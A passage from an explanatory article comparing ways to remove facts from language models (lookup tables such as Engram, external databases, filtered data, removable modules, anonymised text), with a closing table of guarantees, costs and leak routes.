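Other designs give the model a separate place to look things up. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), from Peking University and DeepSeek, describes Engram, a large table addressed by the last two or three tokens. After reading "Frida Zhu", the model would fetch the entries for those tokens, and a gate would control how much of them to use. The tested version has 26.7 billion parameters, 5.7 billion of them in the table. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a Qwen model now have similar layers.

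When Cheng and colleagues switched the table off in a trained model, the model kept only 29–44% of its scores on factual tests but 81–93% on reading comprehension. The reading figures are slightly inflated because some of the tests are multiple-choice. On a four-option test where the intact model scored 78%, guessing alone would keep about a third of that score.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the table is the main store of facts, but their experiment doesn't quite establish this. The table also recognises names such as "Diana, Princess of Wales", which an ordinary model pieces together over several layers. With the table off, the rest of the model may fail to recognise Diana and so fail to retrieve facts that it still stores. The model had also never trained without the table, so switching it off could disrupt other processing. For that reason, Cheng and colleagues concentrated on the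 factual and reading tests, which leaves open how much general reasoning survives.

*Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) stores specific facts in an external database, which the model learns to query. Removing a fact, such as Zhu's birthplace, then means deleting its entry. On the TOFU benchmark, this removed facts instantly without harming general abilities, though the models were fairly small. Deletion guarantees forgetting only if the model's weights haven't also learned the fact.

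### How much reasoning these models keep

The filtered and anonymised models can clearly use information that someone supplies. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models also did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, so keeping them ignorant of one subject did not cause broad damage. These results are the best evidence that a model can lack knowledge and still reason normally. The evidence for GRAM is weaker because Roland and colleagues measured how well it predicts text, not how well it solves problems.

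None of these studies tested whether a model could work out something it had never learned. D'Ambrosio and colleagues came closest, with small filtered models that produced untested ideas about dental care. A more direct test would train a model without the string-matching algorithm KMP, then give it the problem that Zhao and colleagues gave their unlearned models. GRAM could reduce the compute needed for this test. A developer could train a module on text about KMP, stop the general weights from learning from that text, and compare the model's attempts at the problem with the module on and off. The boundary problem would remain, because the module might also learn ideas that the model needs for other algorithms.

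In reply to a reader's question, Roland and colleagues said that removing knowledge would still be useful once models can re-derive it, because working something out from supplied text takes more computation than remembering it, and a company can monitor what users supply. Once the weights are public, the company can no longer do that monitoring.

### Guarantees, costs and leaks

| Approach | Why the fact should be absent | Main cost | What could still leak in |
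|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered data | The model never trained on the text | A separate training run for each set of removed subjects | Missed passages and indirect clues |
| Fresh copy of a suppressed model | The new weights learn only from the old model's outputs | Almost as much computation as retraining | Anything the outputs reveal, including over-suppressed answers |
| Removable modules | Most of the learning goes into weights that the developer deletes | About one training run, with subjects chosen in advance | Sensitive text that also changes the general weights |
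| Anonymised text | Names and facts don't appear together | Anonymising all training text and every prompt | Missed names and recognisable descriptions |
| Separate memory | The fact is in a table or database that can be removed | A new model design, trained from the start | Facts that the other weights also learn |

Filtering gives the most direct guarantee, but only if the developer knows what to remove before training starts. If Zhu asks for deletion a year after the model's release, the developer can filter the biography out of the next model's training data. Deleting the birthplace from the current model is easy only if it is stored in a database or a removable part. Otherwise the developer must choose between making a fresh copy, which takes almost as much computation as retraining, and ordinary unlearning, which may leave Shanghai in the weights.
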